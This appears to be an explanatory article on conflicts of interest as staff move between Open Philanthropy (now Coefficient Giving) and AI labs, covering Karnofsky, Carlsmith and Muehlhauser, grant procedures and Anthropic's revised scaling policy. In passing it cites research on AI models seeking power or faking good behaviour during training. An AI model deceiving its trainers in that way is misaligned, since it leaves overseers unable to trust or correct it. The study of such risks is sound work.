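# Staff moves between Open Philanthropy and frontier AI labs as a conflict-of-interest question

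## Open Philanthropy, its ties to AI labs and its conflict-of-interest rules

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker, is one of the largest funders of work on the risks of advanced AI. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Several of Open Philanthropy's leaders, researchers and advisers have taken jobs, board seats or trustee posts at frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models), mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. Many Open Philanthropy grantees study these labs, test their models or try to influence how governments regulate them. A grantmaker who hopes to work at a lab may therefore have a personal stake in decisions about such grants, though critics and defenders disagree about how much that stake matters.

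### Whose money, and who decides

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its staff worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). Its leadership changed the name to Coefficient Giving partly to show other donors that they could use its services too. By the time it announced the change, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Other donors provided a little over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026).

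The "Open" in the organisation's old name also stood for transparency. In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote publicly about the possible drawbacks of new hires. They stopped doing this as the organisation grew, so outsiders now have less material for checking how a particular grant came about.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected for 2026. August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million, about as much as all of 2025. AI is only one of the organisation's causes. Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) sets out $4.5 billion for global health over three years. Few other AI safety funders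 come close to Coefficient Giving's spending, so a research group it turns down has a limited number of alternatives. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), although it has grown quickly since.

Each grant starts with a grant investigator, the staff member who examines a possible grant and recommends for or against it. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual sequence. The investigator talks to a potential grantee and writes up the idea for a manager or another senior colleague. If that person agrees, the investigator looks into the case, typically for one to three months, and then sends a fuller write-up to the manager and senior leadership, who decide on conditional approval. The organisation then recommends the grant to the body that will pay it, such as Good Ventures or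 the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That body does its own legal checks, but over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have been funded, so in practice the investigator and the approvers decide. Some senior staff also have a small pool for "discretionary" grants, which skip the standard approval.

Coefficient Giving has recently reduced the number of people who must approve a grant. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator, and one recent grant of $10 million was approved 12 days after the first conversation. The leadership made these changes because it thinks that transformative AI may be close and that delay is harmful. As a side effect, fewer colleagues can notice if an investigator's judgement has slipped.

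### Three sources of conflict

A conflict of interest is a private interest or relationship that could bias an official decision, or that others could reasonably think might bias it. It exists whether or not the decision turns out to be biased, so evidence of a conflict is not yet evidence that someone decided badly. In its staff policy, Case Western Reserve University (2026) distinguishes actual, potential and perceived conflicts and treats all of them as a routine part of university life, to be managed through disclosure. A revolving door is the movement of people between a body that funds, oversees or judges an industry and the companies in that industry.

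Arguments about Open Philanthropy's ties to AI labs often fail to distinguish between employment, family and money. Employment ties include both past jobs and jobs a person hopes to get. The best-known example is Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who went on to work at Anthropic. In his 2025 letter, chief executive Alexander Berger writes that some of the people he tries to recruit are also considering safety jobs at AI companies "where they could earn millions of dollars a year".

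Family ties can outlast job changes. In a footnote to the same letter, Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, in December 2025. MATS is a grantee, not a lab, but this is the same kind of tie as a marriage between a grantmaker and a lab executive.

Financial holdings may belong to a member of staff or to the funder itself, as with Good Ventures' shares in Anthropic, which Bass (2026), a critic of the company, values at more than $7.7 billion. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving addressed part of this problem by committing to donate to a malaria charity, by default, any equity (shares or rights to them) it receives from investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep the funder's AI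 policy work "credibly independent". The commitment covers future equity, so it does not apply to shares that Good Ventures already had. Selling every share would also leave conflicts of interest that arise from marriages or job offers.

### The written policy

The organisation has published only a summary of its conflict-of-interest rules. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, defines a conflict as an actual or perceived clash between a person's private interests and their official responsibilities.

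Every grant investigator must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might come up in their work. Where there could be an overlap with their grants, Coefficient Giving asks them to name:

- family, romantic partners and close friends
- anyone who provides them with financial support
- prior employers
- professional mentors and mentees
- any other interest from which a conflict may arise.

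Investigators update the list of conflicts at least once a year, and the organisation encourages them to add new ones as they arise. The legal team reviews the list, in consultation with leadership and sometimes with the investigator, and recommends what to do. The remedies range from telling the other approvers, to having an independent reviewer evaluate the grant, to removing the investigator from the investigation. The choice depends on the intensity of the conflict, the risk of real or perceived bias, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Finding such a reviewer could be hard in a field where the qualified people mostly know one another. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure that the manager and other approvers know about the conflict and the agreed steps.

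Separate rules cover investments. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list or on material information that is not public.

The 2025 text, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, set out almost the same procedure in more detail. It divided conflicts into one-off and ongoing ones and gave examples, such as a team member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. It also described a "material conflicts" list, drawn up by the legal team, which required the investigator to take certain steps. The 2026 text omits the examples and the list, and under it the legal team "recommends mitigation measures". This may only be a change of wording, since the newer text still refers to required steps.

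The main addition in 2026 concerns nonprofit boards. Directors owe duties of confidentiality and loyalty, which Coefficient Giving acknowledges can conflict with a grantmaker's job. It now generally discourages staff from joining boards, especially those of grantees or potential grantees, though they can still serve under certain conditions. It suggests that they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. The new guidance would discourage arrangements like Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which he took while running Open Philanthropy.

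Prior employers are on the list of things to disclose, but neither summary mentions job talks with a company the person might join, or a cooling-off period, a set time after leaving a post during which certain jobs or contacts are off limits. A catch-all clause may cover the job talks. Under it, staff should bring any other potential conflict to the legal team as soon as they can reasonably foresee it "concretely arising". Someone holding an offer from a lab would surely have to speak up, but someone who has had a friendly lunch with a lab's head of research might sincerely think that nothing concrete had arisen yet. The stated consequence of not disclosing is that it may count as a performance issue, which is a weak deterrent for someone about to resign. The full internal policy is not public and may contain firmer rules on job talks and cooling-off periods.

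### What federal officials must do

US federal law explicitly addresses both situations, although neither of the statutes below binds a private funder. Under 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal statute, executive branch employees need a waiver to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects the financial interests of an organisation with which they are negotiating for a job or have arranged to work. Regulations on impartiality also cover non-financial conflicts. In one ethics agreement published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, an official promises to stay out of matters in which a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality, unless the official first gets authorisation.

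Under 18 U.S.C. 207, former federal employees may never represent someone else before the government on a matter involving specific parties in which they took part personally and substantially. If the matter was only under their official responsibility during their last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also face a one-year cooling-off period for contacts with their old agency. These rules allowed Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, to join the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. For a year, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of the firm's clients, but he could still advise them behind the scenes, as the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight pointed out in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*.

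If a foundation adopted a rule modelled on section 208, an investigator negotiating for a job at Anthropic clearly could not work on a grant to the company. The rule might not cover a grant to an outside group that tests Anthropic's models, because federal officials look for a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances, and the effect of one such grant is usually neither. A funder that wanted to cover those grants would have to name them in its policy.

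### Does the prospect of a job bias people?

Economists have two rival predictions about revolving doors. One is that people who hope to be hired go easy on their future employer, or spend their time building connections instead of doing their job well. The other is that they work harder to show their skill, because employers pay for it. Good evidence supports each prediction, from different professions.

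Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. They used the ratings of benchmark agencies to estimate what an unbiased rating would have been. They then used difference-in-differences, comparing how the gap between the two sets of ratings changed for companies that hired an analyst and for companies that did not. Before switching jobs, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers. Cornaggia et al. found no sign that the same analysts inflated the ratings of other firms, which makes it hard to attribute the result to general optimism. Judged against market-based measures of credit quality, the inflated ratings had also become less informative.

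Grant investigators usually assess third parties that study or criticise a lab, whereas a credit analyst who changes sides has rated the company that later hires them. An investigator could therefore usually favour a lab only indirectly, such as by turning down a harsh critic or preferring a gentler evaluator. This would be much harder to detect than a biased credit rating, because several agencies rate the same company, but there is rarely a second funder's decision on the same proposal to compare against.

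The evidence for the more optimistic prediction comes from lawyers at the SEC. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The paper measured how aggressive each lawyer had been by the damages collected, whether the case also went to criminal prosecutors, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

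In cases that involved damages, lawyers who left for private firms had won larger amounts than their colleagues. Otherwise the two groups looked much alike. The difference was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and a charge against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. Abler lawyers might both win more and get better offers, but the results held after controlling for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving.

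On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when the lawyers worked in Washington, or when they went on to firms that already employed many former SEC staff. The published version, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), reports the same mixed results. The exception for firms with many former SEC staff is a concern for AI safety, where people move within a small community and a lab may already employ several of a grantmaker's former colleagues. In a smaller sample, the 2014 manuscript also found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and the rest. If that carried over to grantmaking, the past jobs that investigators have to list would matter less than their future jobs, which they are not explicitly asked about.

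It is doubtful how much of the study's findings apply to grantmakers. An SEC lawyer's toughness is on the public record, and a defence firm has an obvious use for someone who knows how the SEC builds a case. A lab might likewise hire a grantmaker for sound judgement about AI risk, which good grantmaking would display, but no figure comparable to damages measures that judgement. More important, the study covers only cases that the SEC had decided to bring. It could not include investigations that lawyers had quietly dropped, and deciding what to pursue or drop is most of a grantmaker's job.

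Both effects can also occur in the same profession. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) reports Elisabeth Kempf's estimate that credit analysts' ratings became 38–44% more accurate when their chance of being hired by an underwriting bank rose by one standard deviation. She too found evidence of capture. In *Revolving Elites* (2019), Cox and Thomas reviewed the research on the SEC and called it inconclusive.

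Self-interest alone would be enough for either prediction to hold, but people can also come to share an industry's outlook through constant contact with it, even if they don't want a job or a favour. ProMarket describes this among SEC lawyers, who deal with defence lawyers throughout a case and hardly ever meet the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. Grantmakers who spend their days with lab researchers could be influenced in the same way. A disclosure list would include some of their friendships with researchers, but a grantmaker who has adopted a lab's outlook may not think of that as an interest to declare.

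## Holden Karnofsky's move from grantmaking to Anthropic

Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy until 2023, jointly with Alexander Berger from 2021. During his time as leader, some of the people closest to him left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and he joined them there in January 2025.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the deal Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit the lab about once a week and wanted to encourage alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy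 problems and high-quality basic research.

At the bottom of the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Open Philanthropy singled out OpenAI and DeepMind as the labs most worth being close to, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", and it consulted its advisers again while working out the grant. It did not name the ones it consulted or say whether Amodei and Christiano kept out of the discussion, so OpenAI employees may have advised it on whether to fund OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also did not mention any recusal by Karnofsky, although it is hard to see how he could have stayed out of a grant that depended on his own board seat.

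OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017, so the grant could not raise the value of any shares. The conflict of interest at that time came from friendship and family ties. It later became financial, and Karnofsky has since acknowledged an interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through his wife.

Some early criticism was about what OpenAI gained from the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, the lab must have been getting a safety funder's endorsement instead. If he was right, the personal ties were a bigger problem than the sum suggests, because an endorsement is only valuable if it is independent. Open Philanthropy defended the size of the grant by arguing that a lab at the frontier would have far more influence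 than a group working only on risk if transformative AI came within about 20 years. It was also comfortable giving a large sum because OpenAI had other sources of income.

### Stepping back from OpenAI and from grantmaking

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety research. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. The three years of funding had ended by then, and his close family ties to a new competitor would have made his position as a director awkward. It is unclear which of these, if either, made him leave.

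Karnofsky's departure from OpenAI's board ended his conflict of interest there but not the one at Open Philanthropy. Berger, his co-chief executive, led the work on global health and wellbeing, which left AI mainly to Karnofsky. He therefore oversaw AI safety grants while Daniela Amodei was president of Anthropic, a company that the grantees studied.

In March 2023 Karnofsky took leave to work on AI safety standards, under which labs would agree not to build or release systems that tests showed were too dangerous. He said he was worried about transformative AI arriving soon and preferred helping to build several organisations to running one indefinitely. He did not cite his marriage as a reason. He and the funders had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could manage without him.

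In July, Karnofsky's leave from running the organisation became permanent. He announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would stay on as Director of AI Strategy and work only on AI. An applicant for an AI grant could easily have assumed from his job title that he still had a say in who got money.

In 2023, while still on Open Philanthropy's staff, Karnofsky also worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, to develop the idea of a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and pitch it to labs. Anthropic, his wife's company, adopted the first RSP that September as a way to regulate itself.

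### The Carnegie post and the argument over divestment

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He planned to study which AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, how to spot them early and what protections they would require.

In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) gave his reasons for leaving Open Philanthropy. He no longer had much to do with grantmaking, but people were confused about his role because he had overseen it in the past. He called this confusion "a significant problem". He also wanted to get away from the power that funders have over the people around them. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from more clarity about who made its funding decisions, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company.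 He would stay on its board, "at least for the time being".

Open Philanthropy's own announcement listed Karnofsky's achievements at some length but left out his marriage and the conflict of interest, which was one of his main reasons for leaving. The family connection was older than the organisation. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Moskovitz thanked Daniela Amodei for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco, where he first met Moskovitz and Tuna.

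Another commenter thought the move made sense but that the conflict was, if anything, "more alarming" in someone who influences national policy. The commenter guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether he would do anything about it, such as selling the equity.

Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell or give away all of her shares. He said that the decision was hers and that the shares carried important voting rights, so giving them up could affect how Anthropic was governed. He also did not think divesting would make much difference to his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, whether or not she held equity. He left open the possibility that she would divest fully later.

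Karnofsky acknowledged the conflict. He pointed out that he would have no authority over grants at Carnegie, and that readers would have to judge how much to discount his arguments. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it affected them at all. He added that he didn't expect this to reassure everyone.

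The argument about voting rights has weakened since Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders would receive a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no economic rights. Unless the founders have to keep their ordinary shares to remain members of that company, Daniela Amodei could now sell hers without giving up this control.

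The amount at stake is also much larger than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, puts each founder's remaining stake at about $20 billion. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, between 1% and 2% of their holding. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy, but the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who kept the pledge would still have about $4 billion at the current share price.

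Karnofsky was right that selling the shares would not make him impartial, but it would remove a large part of the conflict. If a new law halved Anthropic's value, a family with $20 billion in shares would lose $10 billion, but very little if it had already sold them.

### Joining Anthropic

Karnofsky spent about nine months at Carnegie before he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Anthropic did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman reported it in *Fortune* in February, after he updated his LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson confirmed it. His title was "member of technical staff", and he worked on the RSP and on other safety planning for highly advanced AI. He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, so neither his wife nor his brother-in-law was his direct manager. However, Kaplan is also a co-founder of Anthropic and works closely with both of them.

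Anthropic had no obligation to announce a hire at that level. But Karnofsky was the president's husband and a former head of a major AI safety funder, and he was going to work on the policy that outsiders used to hold the company to account. An announcement would have had little downside for Anthropic and would have prevented a news story about a "quiet" hire.

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic before he joined it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls that he started to spend a lot of time advising the company on its RSP about a year after it adopted the policy. That would be around the autumn of 2024, about six months after he left Open Philanthropy, when he was at Carnegie. A cooling-off period like the federal one would not have prevented this advising, but it would have barred him from approaching Open Philanthropy on Anthropic's behalf until April 2025.

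It is unclear whether Karnofsky was still on Open Philanthropy's board when he joined Anthropic, or whether and when he has since left it. This matters more than his title at either organisation because, if he kept the seat, an Anthropic employee was helping to oversee a funder whose grantees evaluate Anthropic.

Karnofsky explained his decision to join Anthropic in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025 by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Part of the background, in 80,000 Hours' summary, is that his wife's position gave him a big financial stake in Anthropic and made it impossible for others to see him as independent wherever he worked. On this view, he had little independence left to lose by taking the job. That may be true of how others saw him, but an Anthropic employee usually has to ask a manager before publishing a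 criticism of the company, and a scholar at a think tank doesn't.

His main argument was that a company at the frontier, unlike outsiders, can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, try out policies that regulators might later make compulsory, and collect evidence about what the most advanced models can do. He thought outside groups had their own advantages and could do just as much good.

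Critics worry that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic speeds up the race, which could cancel out the benefits of its safety research. Karnofsky replied that this wrongly assumes most labs would like to slow down and are only waiting for the others to do so. In his view, many of the people in charge don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He thought that if Anthropic dropped out, they would be pleased to have one fewer competitor and would find it easier to recruit. He expected AI progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his concerns left the industry. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but thought such an exodus would do more harm than good.

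The disagreement therefore depends on how rival labs would behave if Anthropic stepped back, which nobody has been able to test. Someone with no shares in Anthropic could reach the same conclusion as Karnofsky, but because that conclusion suits shareholders best, it would be more convincing from people without a stake.

### Rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its RSP on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier versions, a model that reached a certain level of capability required specific safeguards, and many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The new version replaces many of these commitments with a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, more outside review and recommendations for the whole industry.

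Karnofsky wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year and had led the work on the new policy, and that he took "significant responsibility" for it. He credited the old RSP with some achievements, including getting teams across the company to work together on defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous help). He doubted this would have happened otherwise.

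The next level of safeguards would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic.

Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic should pause alone. He expected competitors to carry on, and he doubted that a pause would persuade governments to act, because there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic was already in that position. In May 2025 it had switched on stricter protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a randomised controlled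 trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because that finding could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The revised policy angered many readers. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also noted that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company's hands. Another said the revision broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers.

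Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change a lot, and would never have agreed that only the details could change. He accepted that the complaints about promises probably had some truth to them, but was surprised by how few people could say who had promised what. He also denied having changed his own position, and the record supports him. One reader quoted a report of his in which labs commit to delaying a model until the right safeguards are in place, but the same report suggested "escape clauses" for cases where a less careful competitor was about to pull ahead. One critic of the company's employees felt "fine" about what Karnofsky himself had said.

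Another commenter was astonished that people wrote such long replies without mentioning money, when Karnofsky stood to become a billionaire through his marriage once Anthropic went public. The comment does not refute any of his arguments, but it raises a problem for his belief, stated in 2024, that the things he advocated would almost always reduce the value of his wife's shares. Nine months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the new RSP removed a commitment that might have stopped the company from developing its most valuable products. Removing that commitment seems unlikely to have lowered the share price.

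Karnofsky can fairly reply that he already opposed a unilateral pause in 2023, well before he worked for Anthropic. But his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded the company, so his family already had a stake in it when he took that view. The dates can't show whether the stake influenced him.

### Disclosure and withdrawal as a defence

The most serious charge against Karnofsky is that, as a funder, he helped choose which AI safety work got money while his closest relationships were with people who ran or worked at the labs. In his defence, he and Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties early, and he gave up his power in stages, leaving first the OpenAI board, then the job of chief executive, and then Open Philanthropy itself.

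Disclosure is the weaker half of this defence. The statement on the OpenAI grant was unusually frank, but five months later Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such statements by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. The *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some of them seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. Open Philanthropy kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important to the case for a grant. Privacy is a reasonable concern, especially for junior staff, but it made less sense for Karnofsky, whose relationship with Daniela Amodei was already public and who was one of the most powerful people in the field. Someone who looked up an AI grant from 2022 usually couldn't have known whether he had approved it or stepped aside.

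Karnofsky did withdraw, but late. He went on leave in 2023, about two years after Anthropic was founded, and ran Open Philanthropy until then, at first alone and from mid-2021 jointly with Berger. If he had been a federal official, the waiver rule in section 208 would have counted his wife's shares as his own, but it might still have let him decide on most grants to outside evaluators and policy groups.

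None of this shows that he favoured Anthropic. His critics object to his ties, to the OpenAI deal and to the new RSP, but they do not point to a proposal he rejected to protect the company. He may have recused himself from every grant that could have affected it. Open Philanthropy could largely settle the question by publishing a list of the AI grants he approved between 2021 and 2023 and those from which he recused himself.

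## Joe Carlsmith and other staff who took roles at labs

Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy on 31 October 2025 and joined Anthropic two weeks later to help write Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values that Anthropic wants its AI model to have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), he explained the decision at length and raised most of the objections to it himself.

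### A researcher, not a grantmaker

Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the start of 2019 and later led its worldview investigations team, which studied the beliefs about AI that informed the organisation's choice of causes. He wrote reports on whether advanced AI might seek power and whether a model might fake good behaviour during training. Forethought's short profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, gives his former title as senior advisor.

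He seems to have had little or no say in individual grants. His post describes years of research but no funding decisions of his own. The closest examples are a trial project on what earlier grants for cage-free egg campaigns had achieved, and a dinner with colleagues who were weighing a global health grant. His team's research may have affected how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI overall, but it had no close connection to any particular grant. In Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter, Berger writes that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper on AI safety and a funding plan, and that he needs more researchers who can bridge it.

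The conflict of interest therefore mainly concerns Carlsmith's judgement of the labs. One of his team's aims was to let a thoughtful person who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff follow their reasoning and point out where it went wrong. That is harder to do with a verdict on Claude that rests on what Carlsmith has seen inside the company than with a published argument.

### The objections he raised himself

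Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percent chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's future. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try yet. He still expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, largely because, like Karnofsky, he thought a frontier lab could do useful things that outsiders couldn't. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but conceded in a footnote that a fair comparison would have to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

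He did not think his decision depended on this judgement, since he knew people whose safety work seemed good to him at companies that were probably harmful. He also rejected the view that safety advocates should focus on restraining AI development from outside. He argued that restraint gives time for safety research, so someone has to do that research.

Another objection was that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI risk, which could lead to groupthink and make others reluctant to criticise the company. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real problem and a reason for people like him to consider nonprofits, governments and other labs. But he thought Anthropic was the best place for him to do this particular job, and accepted that he was making the concentration worse. Grantmakers have reason to care too, because it is harder to fund a lab's critics when many of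 your former colleagues work there.

Carlsmith also worried that the job would change his views. He had already published most of his core beliefs about AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. He would not promise to keep those beliefs, since he might learn something at the company that justified changing them. That is reasonable, but if his views move closer to Anthropic's, outsiders will struggle to tell whether evidence or company culture persuaded him.

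Before accepting the job, Carlsmith negotiated what he could say in public. He needs Anthropic's sign-off for writing specifically about his work there, such as the constitution. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications team informally updated about his plans. He said that being unable to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave.

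This agreement is generous for a company employee, and it protects his freedom to write about most of the subjects he covered at Open Philanthropy. It doesn't cover his work at Anthropic, the subject on which outsiders most need independent information. If Carlsmith decided that Claude's constitution was dangerous, he would need Anthropic's approval to publish an article explaining why.

Finally, he feared that people would take his move as an endorsement of Anthropic. To some extent it was one, since he would have been less comfortable at some of its competitors. But he listed several disagreements. He was more worried about misalignment than most of the company seemed to be, and would probably have pushed harder for regulation. He criticised its past use of secret non-disparagement agreements, which stop former staff from criticising a company. He also thought revisions to the RSP showed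 the limits of relying on voluntary policies. Less than four months later, Anthropic replaced many of the policy's commitments.

One commenter found it incredible that Carlsmith could write all this and still take the job, and thought he could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Other readers disagreed with the comment by 16 votes to 3. One replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently.

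### Whether he should accept equity

In his post, Carlsmith said he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. A commenter argued that this was not enough, and that someone who evaluates Claude's character should first make sure they won't lose a huge sum of money if they conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real. Employees with equity lose money when the company puts safety ahead of profit, and they could lose a great deal if it dropped out of the race. He thought refusing equity would solve much of the problem, although even a cash salary can make people afraid to cause trouble. But if he accepted it, he could give much of the money away. He also acknowledged personal reasons, including security, the freedom to fund his own projects, helping his family and perhaps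 having children. He planned to accept the equity and the conflict "for now" and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

He was also unsure what general rule would be best. A lab could pay all its staff in cash, or only its safety staff. If it did neither, safety researchers who turned down equity would take a very large pay cut, and some good researchers might work on making models more capable instead. This is a good argument against expecting individuals to refuse equity, but not against paying safety staff the same amount in cash. Anthropic could offer that to the few people who judge whether its models are safe, with little effect on recruitment.

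Another Anthropic employee with equity said that it had almost no effect on their decisions, and that friends, status and not wanting to upset colleagues influenced them much more. This employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of the equity to charity. A reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee may well be right that social pressure matters more, but equity adds to that pressure, and it is much easier to give up than friends are.

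Refusing equity would also affect how seriously other people take an employee's warning. Some commenters suggested that colleagues might listen more closely to a shareholder who stood to lose money by speaking up. The public would probably listen more closely to someone without equity, because many people assume that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before any of his equity would have vested. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and his resignation post got more than 115 million views. But Coxon also gave up his job. If Carlsmith refused equity but stayed, he would be easier to believe than he is now, but he would still depend on Anthropic for his salary and need its approval to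 write about his work. It is unclear whether Carlsmith has since changed his mind about the equity.

### Muehlhauser and Toner on lab boards

Luke Muehlhauser had far more power over grants than Carlsmith did. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 and led its grantmaking on AI governance and policy, according to his Open Philanthropy biography. While in that job, he also served on Anthropic's board. He left the board in May 2024, saying that the seat conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy and its policy advocacy.

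The blogger Zvi did not see this as a conflict. He wrote that if sitting on Anthropic's board was incompatible with arguing for strong regulation, something might be very wrong at Anthropic. One of his readers thought Muehlhauser had kept the less important of his two roles, since Open Philanthropy could easily have found someone with similar views to run its governance grants. The reader also had the impression that these grants mostly supported things Anthropic favoured, such as research on testing models.

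Zvi has a point about the company's purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which, as Anthropic explains, lets directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. A director could therefore support strict regulation in good conscience. But Muehlhauser also had legal duties to Anthropic while he was choosing which groups to fund to influence the rules for Anthropic and its competitors. That is a conflict of interest even if he handled every grant perfectly. The reader's observation about the grants is weak evidence either way, because a funder who agreed with Anthropic and one biased towards it would both support things that Anthropic favoured.

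Muehlhauser removed the conflict by resigning, and kept the role in which he had more influence over other organisations. He probably gave up little, since the Long-Term Benefit Trust was apparently due to take over his seat that July.

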